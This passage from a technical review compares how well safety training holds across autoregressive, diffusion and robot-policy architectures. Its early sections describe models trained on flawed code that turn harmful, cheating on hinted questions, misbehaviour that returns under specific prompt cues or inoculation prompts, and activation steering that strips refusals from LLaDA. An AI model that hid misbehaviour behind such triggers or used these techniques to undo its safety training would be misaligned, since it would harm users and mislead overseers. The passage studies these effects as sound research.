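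The suppression rate alone can be misleading, as the results for the smaller model, Qwen3-4B, show. Gradient ascent reduced its cheating to 0.6%, but the model then correctly answered fewer than 1% of the questions that included hints. GRPO without a supervised warm-up failed to suppress cheating, leaving the rate at 74.8%. Training on the unrelated reasoning examples then lowered the rate to 5.2%, so harmless training can also reduce a bad behavior.

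A second experiment gives better evidence that the suppression method matters. He and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on computer code with hidden security flaws, which also made it give harmful answers to ordinary questions. Supervised fine-tuning on general safety examples lowered the rate of harmful answers from 29.5% to 3.8%, and GRPO after a short supervised warm-up lowered it to a similar 3.2%. After training on another 18,000 examples of flawed code, the rate rose to 14.8% with supervised fine-tuning and 6.3% with GRPO. With PEARL, it started at 1.0% and stayed below 2%. Training on the unrelated reasoning examples hardly changed the rate.

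### Misbehavior that returns with a cue

A behavior that no longer appears in standard tests may still appear under particular prompts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on similar flawed code and tried several remedies for the harmful answers this training causes. They asked the usual test questions with and without an instruction to write the answer as a Python string, a format that resembles the coding context of the training data.

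One remedy was to mix the flawed code with harmless conversations. With 20% flawed code in the mix, GPT-4o gave harmful answers in less than 0.4% of cases without the instruction and in 22.3% with it. For GPT-4.1, the rates were at most 2.1% and 31.2%.

Training on the flawed code first and on 10,000 harmless conversations afterwards worked much better. GPT-4o then gave harmful answers to only 0.41% of the questions with the instruction, or about 10 out of 2,400, though this was still about ten times the rate without it. A model that sees both kinds of data together can learn to behave differently depending on the form of the prompt, so in the mixed case the harmful behavior may never have been common without the instruction. Other cues might still bring out more harmful behavior in the model that received harmless training afterwards.

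**Inoculation prompts.** The third remedy is to train with a system prompt that makes the bad behavior look expected. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 learned facts that fit Adolf Hitler's biography under the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When asked their name without this instruction, most of the models trained with it claimed to be Hitler in at most 1% of answers, compared with 31% for models trained without it. When the question came with the instruction, their rate was close to 100%. It also rose under the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", although the results varied greatly between training runs.

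The source of the training answers also mattered. In a separate experiment, GPT-4.1 learned to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions. Under the original training prompt, it then gave harmful answers to 11.6% of the test questions if GPT-4.1 itself had generated the training answers, and 21.6% if another model had. Dubiński and colleagues found a similar benefit in one other model but not in a third.

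**Response length.** Safety training can seem more durable than it is because of superficial features of the training data, such as response length. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first, 40 safe examples seemed enough to stop the harmful answers, and the second round of risky advice did not bring them back. However, the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and the second round of risky advice made the model harmful again. They studied only one model in detail, but differences in length could distort other retraining experiments too.

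### The method and the architecture

After further training of Stable Diffusion 1.4, the recognition rate for erased celebrities ranged from 0.4% to 96.5%, depending on the erasure method. If a study compared one erased diffusion model with one retrained language model, the choice of methods alone could therefore determine which appeared more durable. What returns also depends on the concept erased. Celebrities returned after MACE but objects didn't, and after the version of ESD that changes only cross-attention, the golf ball returned but Van Gogh's style didn't.

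These experiments measure the spread between methods within one architecture but not the spread between architectures, so they don't show whether the method matters more than the architecture. The two may also interact. UCE gave the most durable erasure of celebrities in Stable Diffusion but barely suppressed objects in Infinity, although Zhong and colleagues had to adapt it and the networks differ in other ways. Training on chosen noise requires a model that starts from noise, and PEARL requires one that can continue a partly written answer.

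To separate the two effects, an experiment would have to test several suppression methods in each architecture, give all the models the same further training and, as with the robot, make the behavior equally rare at the start. The same shift of 0.7 in log-odds raises a behavior that starts at 6% by about 5 percentage points, but one that starts at 0.1% by only 0.1, so suppression would look far more durable in the second model even though the training had shifted the log-odds equally in both.

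## Comparisons across architectures on matched data or weights

None of the studies described here gives matched autoregressive, diffusion and flow-based policies the same preference training and then measures whether a suppressed behavior returns. Several come close to one part of that experiment by keeping the training data, the starting weights or most of the network the same and changing how the model produces its output.

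### Two text models trained on the same stories

In *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Vicentino (2026) trained one model of each kind on the same 50 million tokens of simple children's stories. Both were 12-layer transformers trained for 20,000 steps, about six and a half passes through the data. Each model then wrote 1,000 passages of 128 tokens.

The diffusion model's openings were much more varied than the autoregressive model's. The autoregressive model began 99.8% of its passages with "Once", and only 3.3% of its passages had a unique five-word opening, compared with 93.4% for the diffusion model. The two models were almost equally varied over whole passages. Self-BLEU, which measures how much each passage overlaps with the others (lower is more varied), was 0.341 for the autoregressive model and 0.334 for the diffusion model. The autoregressive model had a slightly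 higher share of distinct four-word sequences.

Vicentino attributes the openings to the architecture, since only the diffusion model can write the middle of a story before its beginning. But the sampling settings could also explain much of the gap. The autoregressive model used a temperature of 0.8 and nucleus sampling, which keeps only the most likely tokens that together reach 90% probability. If a model gives "Once" a probability of 85% and fifteen other words 1% each, the lower temperature raises "Once" to 94.5%. Nucleus sampling then discards every other word, so every passage begins with "Once". The diffusion model, by contrast, started at a temperature of 1.2 and had a penalty for repeating words.

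The two models may also have started at different points in a story. In one published sample, the diffusion model writes the end of a conversation before "Once upon a time", as if the passage came from the middle of a longer text. If the autoregressive model always started at the beginning of a story, the openings would differ for that reason alone. Grammatical errors, which were more common in the diffusion model's text, also make an opening more likely to be unique.

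The diffusion model had 31.6% more parameters and was still improving when training stopped, whereas the autoregressive model had begun to overfit after 14,000 steps. Vicentino trained each model only once and did no preference fine-tuning. The experiment therefore concerns how varied a model's outputs might be before preference training, not how that training affects their variety.

### Adding autoregressive updates to diffusion models

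Many diffusion language models start from the weights of an autoregressive model. Dream-7B, for example, started from Qwen2.5-7B. Researchers can therefore take the weight changes from fine-tuning the autoregressive model and add them to the diffusion model.

Qin, Abdelraheem and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Diffusion Language Models with Autoregressive Post-Training Weights*, do this with simple arithmetic. (Their method is called A2D but has nothing to do with the refusal training of the same name.) Let $A_b$ be the weights of the autoregressive base model, $A_p$ its weights after fine-tuning, and $D_b$ the weights of the diffusion base model. The new diffusion model has the weights

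$$D_b+\alpha\,(A_p-A_b),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. If fine-tuning raised some weight from 0.50 to 0.52 in the autoregressive model, and the same weight is 0.70 in the diffusion model, then $\alpha=1$ makes it 0.72. No further training is needed.

If the diffusion model also has a fine-tuned version $D_p$, the two updates can be blended:

$$D_b+(1-\lambda)(D_p-D_b)+\lambda\,(A_p-A_b).$$

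The table shows the results for Dream-7B, in percent. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, GSM8K and MATH-500 test mathematics, and HumanEval+ tests coding.

| Update added to Dream's base model | IFEval | GSM8K | MATH-500 | HumanEval+ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 49.7 | 66.5 | 20.8 | 48.8 |
| Autoregressive | 59.2 | 81.7 | 40.2 | 54.9 |
| Diffusion | 63.0 | 83.0 | 38.4 | 51.8 |
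| Blend of both | 72.8 | 83.7 | 45.0 | 59.8 |

The autoregressive update nearly doubled Dream's score on MATH-500, raising it about as much as Dream's own instruction training did. Because the developers of Qwen and Dream used different training data, Qin and colleagues also ran a more controlled test, fine-tuning both base models on the same 100,000 mathematics examples. They then did the same with coding examples and a related pair of models. In both tests, the transferred update gave the diffusion model much of the benefit of direct training, and sometimes a larger benefit.

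Successful transfer suggests that some of what a model learns in training lies in representations that the two architectures share, rather than in the sampler. Qin and colleagues found further evidence inside the diffusion model, where the two updates changed final-layer representations in much more similar directions than random updates of the same size did. The updates themselves were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of 0.009 for mathematics and 0.016 for coding. These values are still far above the 0.00001 or so typical of two random directions among seven billion weights. Two autoregressive training runs on different examples might also produce quite different updates, so the low similarity may have little to do with architecture.

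The blended update also changed the order in which Dream filled in its answers. Dream's instruction-trained version solved 38.4% of the MATH-500 problems. When the blended model chose the words and the instruction-trained version chose the order of positions, the score rose to 42.8%. When the roles were reversed, it was 42.2%. The new order was no closer to left-to-right writing. An update learned partly from left-to-right training can therefore affect choices that an autoregressive model does not make. However, the blend also weakens Dream's own update, which may account for some of the change.

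The evidence that updates transfer between architectures is weaker for reinforcement learning, which is closer to preference fine-tuning. Qin and colleagues transferred an update from reinforcement learning on code to the diffusion model DiffuCoder, and its scores on three coding benchmarks changed by −1.3, +1.0 and −0.2 points. Blending this update with DiffuCoder's own reinforcement learning update raised the score on one benchmark from 66.9% to 69.0%, but weakening DiffuCoder's own update alone raised it to 69.6%.

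Transfer in the other direction gave mixed results. Dream's update raised the autoregressive model's IFEval score from 40.5% to 46.7% but lowered its GSM8K score from 62.5% to 56.0%. Qin and colleagues suggest that the asymmetry arises because the diffusion model was derived from the model on which the autoregressive update was learned, whereas the diffusion update may rely on changes that the autoregressive model never went through. Very large updates, from continued pretraining on mathematics or code, didn't transfer at all.

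The benchmarks covered instruction following, mathematics, code and questions about medical images. Qin and colleagues did not test refusals or any other safety behavior, so their results don't show whether a suppressed behavior would stay suppressed after the transfer.

### Adding preference updates

Lin, Xiong and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to DPO in *AR-MAP*. They trained autoregressive models on preference pairs for helpfulness, truthfulness or mathematics and added the resulting weight updates to diffusion models of the same ancestry. They also trained the diffusion models directly with DPO, using the likelihood bound for masked text. This is the closest of these studies to matched preference training. The table gives the change in score, in points, after direct DPO training.

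| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B, autoregressive | SDAR-8B, diffusion | Qwen2.5-7B, autoregressive | Dream-7B, diffusion |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GSM8K | +2.1 | +0.1 | +1.0 | +3.2 |
| MATH-500 | +8.2 | +0.4 | +11.2 | +0.6 |
| IFEval | +10.1 | +6.9 | +8.9 | +21.1 |
| AlpacaEval (helpfulness) | +8.5 | +28.2 | +16.5 | +8.6 |
| Arena-Hard (helpfulness) | +3.0 | +20.0 | +17.6 | +16.2 |
| TruthfulQA | +4.3 | +2.1 | +2.4 | +2.8 |

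In both pairs, DPO improved MATH-500 scores much more in the autoregressive model. But the autoregressive models were base models, which can gain a lot just by learning to present their answers properly, while the diffusion models had already had instruction training. The diffusion models also trained with batches a quarter of the size, so they made about four times as many updates on the same data. On the two helpfulness benchmarks, the diffusion model gained more in one pair and less in the other. Each score in the table is for the kind of preference the model was trained on, so the table doesn't show how training on one behavior affects another.

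Transferring the autoregressive update worked better than training the diffusion model directly. SDAR's average score rose from 57.1 to 72.2 with the transferred update, compared with 66.7 for ordinary DPO and 70.3 for VRPO, which reduces random error in the likelihood estimates. The transferred update was learned with exact log-probabilities, so the result is consistent with the idea that noisy likelihood estimates hold back preference training in diffusion models.

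Lin and colleagues had to amplify the updates to get these results. On AlpacaEval, SDAR scored 31.3 before the transfer, 52.2 with the update at its original strength and 72.8 with it multiplied by four. But its GSM8K score fell from 90.8 to 60.4 when they increased the factor from two to three. They argue that amplification is necessary because converting a model to diffusion changes its weights far more than DPO does, which weakens the effect of the preference update.

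This explanation is doubtful. Dream's conversion changed the weights about 32 times as much as Qwen's instruction training did, yet Qin and colleagues got their best transfer result with $\alpha=0.9$. The DPO updates may instead have been small. If log-probabilities change in proportion to the weights, multiplying a DPO update by four has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by four, because the ideal shift in log-probability is proportional to $r/\beta$. Amplification would then also make rejected outputs much rarer and could reduce variety. Lin and colleagues measured neither variety nor refusals. Applying the amplified update to the autoregressive model would show whether the need for amplification is related to diffusion.

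### One set of weights with two samplers

Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion, another model that Qin and colleagues studied, can generate text either autoregressively or by diffusion with the same weights. Any difference between its two modes must therefore come from how it generates text. The table gives results, in percent, for the three-billion-parameter version. The autoregressive update comes from Ministral 3, the model that Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion descends from.

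| Weights | Sampler | IFEval | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Base | Diffusion | 23.2 | 59.1 | 40.0 |
| Base | Autoregressive | 21.1 | 52.1 | 50.4 |
| Base plus autoregressive update | Diffusion | 60.6 | 88.1 | 52.6 |
| Base plus autoregressive update | Autoregressive | 59.0 | 89.2 | 60.4 |
| Own instruction training | Diffusion | 68.0 | 89.2 | 76.8 |
| Own instruction training | Autoregressive | 68.8 | 87.6 | 76.0 |

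The autoregressive update improved instruction following by 37.4 points with diffusion sampling and 37.9 with autoregressive sampling. The base and updated models used different prompt formats, which could affect the size of both gains but hardly explains their similarity. After the model's own instruction training, the two samplers' scores differed by less than two points on each of the three benchmarks. On a set of 30 competition problems, the model solved three with diffusion sampling and seven with autoregressive sampling, but 30 problems are too few for a firm conclusion.

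This is good evidence that the choice of sampler need not change how well instruction training works. It is weaker evidence about training with different architectures, because the developers trained this model for both kinds of generation. Average scores could also miss differences in rare behavior. A model that refuses 99% of harmful requests with one sampler and 97% with the other would get almost the same benchmark score with both, but it would comply three times as often with the second. Counting refusals in both modes, with and without a harmful opening, would test directly for such differences.

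### A refusal direction from LLaDA in Llama 3

In *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues, 2025), the shared element is a direction in the network's internal activity instead of a weight update. For harmful and harmless prompts, they averaged the activity at a particular layer and token and took the difference $v$ between the two averages, scaled to length one. They then removed this direction from the activity $h$ throughout generation:

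$$\tilde h=h-(h\cdot v)\,v.$$

Removing a direction from LLaDA's activity lowered the share of harmful requests it refused from 97% to 0%. For Chinese translations of the requests, removing the same direction lowered refusals from 97% to 1%. Removing LLaDA's direction from the activity of Llama 3, an autoregressive model of similar size, didn't measurably change refusals. The paper concludes that the way a model represents safety depends on its architecture.

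The result doesn't support that conclusion, because the two models were trained separately, and there is no reason to expect separately trained networks to represent refusal along the same direction, even if they have the same architecture. Both networks use 4,096 numbers per token, so if LLaDA's direction is unrelated to anything in Llama 3, removing it from Llama 3's activations reduces their squared length by only 1/4,096 on average. A fairer test would transfer a refusal direction between Qwen2.5 and Dream, or between two separately trained autoregressive models.

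Refusal is represented similarly in both architectures. A single direction controls most refusals in LLaDA, as it does in the autoregressive models for which Shnaidman and colleagues' method was first developed. In LLaDA, however, a direction taken from tokens before the user's request removed refusals almost as well as one taken from tokens after it, leaving 4% rather than 0%. In an autoregressive model, those earlier tokens can't carry information about the request, because each token can draw only on the ones before it. This difference comes from the attention pattern and doesn't show that refusal is easier to undo in either architecture.

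### Robot policies with different action heads

Large robot policies usually consist of a vision-language model (the backbone) and an action head that turns the backbone's output into movements. The head may be autoregressive, regression-based or flow-based, and researchers can attach different heads to the same backbone.

*Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) reports results for three such pairs on VLA-Arena, a set of simulated tasks. All the policies were fine-tuned on the same task data. The last column covers tasks that require extrapolating beyond the training examples.

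| Backbone | Policy | Action head | All tasks | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Llama 2 | OpenVLA | Autoregressive | 39.3% | 36.7% |
| Llama 2 | OpenVLA-OFT | Regression | 39.9% | 30.4% |
| PaliGemma | π0-FAST | Autoregressive | 25.6% | 4.2% |
| PaliGemma | π0 | Flow | 42.3% | 32.7% |
| Qwen3-VL | Qwen3-VL-OFT | Regression | 33.4% | 24.7% |
| Qwen3-VL | Qwen3-VL-π | Flow | 34.1% | 22.4% |

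No type of head consistently generalizes best. The autoregressive head did better than regression at extrapolation with one backbone and far worse than flow with another. Regression and flow were nearly equal on Qwen3-VL, much as they were in Pan and colleagues' matched comparison on robot benchmarks. Some pairs also differed in their earlier robot training. An autoregressive head has to convert continuous movements into tokens, which loses detail, and *Beyond Data Scaling* attributes the weakness of its own autoregressive head to this loss.

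A more controlled experiment used one backbone, Qwen3-VL-4B, and varied the heads. The researchers first trained the backbone on a broad collection of robot data with one or more heads, then attached a new head with random weights and fine-tuned the whole policy on simulated two-armed tasks.

| Head during fine-tuning | No earlier robot training | Earlier training with the same kind of head | Earlier training with all three heads |
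|---|---:|---:|---:|
| OFT (regression) | 61.7% | 78.8% | 80.5% |
| PI (flow) | 60.5% | 75.4% | 77.0% |
| GR00T (flow) | 51.2% | 71.7% | 76.0% |

Without earlier robot training, the two flow heads differed by 9.3 points, while PI differed from the regression head by 1.2. Earlier robot training had a larger effect, adding 15 to 25 points. Researchers who compare a single flow policy with a single regression policy could therefore easily mistake an effect of the head's design or the backbone's training for an effect of the architecture.

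The head used in earlier training can affect what the backbone learns. A backbone trained earlier with only the regression head had a 55.1% success rate with the PI flow head, lower than the 60.5% for a backbone with no robot training. Adding GR00T to the earlier training raised the success rate with the PI head to 63.1%. *Beyond Data Scaling* argues that training with one head organizes the backbone's information in a way that other heads can't easily use.

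This seems to conflict with the successful transfer between language models, but those experiments didn't replace the output layer with an untrained one. Autoregressive and masked diffusion language models also predict words from a shared vocabulary, whereas a regression head and a flow head need different features from the backbone. What a model learns in training may therefore transfer better between some architectures than others. These robot experiments used only supervised training, and success rates don't show which modes a policy kept.

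### Action heads after reinforcement learning

Chen and colleagues tested their two methods for flow-based robot models, Flow-Noise and Flow-SDE, under unfamiliar conditions. They trained π0.5 on 4,352 combinations of objects, containers and table scenes, then changed the images, the objects and instructions, or the starting positions and robot poses.

| Policy | Training conditions | New images | New objects or instructions | New positions or poses |
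|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before reinforcement learning | 40.1% | 40.2% | 16.6% | 22.4% |
| Flow-SDE | 90.9% | 68.0% | 34.5% | 45.4% |
| Flow-Noise | 89.7% | 69.9% | 35.5% | 54.9% |

Chen and colleagues consider the relative gains in training and unfamiliar conditions comparable, but they compare Flow-SDE's 127% gain in training conditions with Flow-Noise's 102% gain in unfamiliar ones. Flow-SDE's own gain in unfamiliar conditions was 87%. The gap is wider in log-odds of success, which Flow-SDE raised by 2.7 in training conditions and by 1.0 to 1.2 in each unfamiliar condition. When Chen and colleagues trained a policy on 45 tasks from the Meta-World benchmark and tested it on five others, success on the new tasks fluctuated without improving overall, although the policy kept the skills it had before.

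These limits may have more to do with which weights were trained than with flow matching. To save memory, Chen and colleagues froze the backbone and trained only the action head, which has 300 million of the model's 3.3 billion parameters. They suspect that the frozen backbone limited the gains on new images. In an autoregressive robot model such as OpenVLA, the language model itself produces the action tokens, so reinforcement learning normally changes the backbone too. Comparing the two models directly would therefore mix the effect of the action head with the effect of training the backbone.

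The choice of algorithm can also matter as much as the head. In Chen and colleagues' LIBERO experiments, the flow-based π0 succeeded in 57.6% of runs before reinforcement learning, 90.0% after training with GRPO and 96.0% with PPO, another common policy-gradient algorithm. Both training methods used the same model and flow head.

*Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Flow-Matching Policies for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Lyu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compares policies with different heads on LIBERO. Its flow-based policy succeeded in 87.2% of runs after reinforcement learning, compared with 81.0% for VLA-RL, an autoregressive policy also trained with reinforcement learning, and 79.2% for GRAPE, which was trained on preferences with DPO. These policies differ in backbone and algorithm as well as head. The flow-based policy also kept the original π0 weights frozen and relied on a steering network,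 so its original behavior would be recoverable. The comparison includes the autoregressive version of π0 but not the supervised flow version. Chen and colleagues list a 94.2% success rate for that version on the same benchmark, which is higher than the 87.2% after reinforcement learning.
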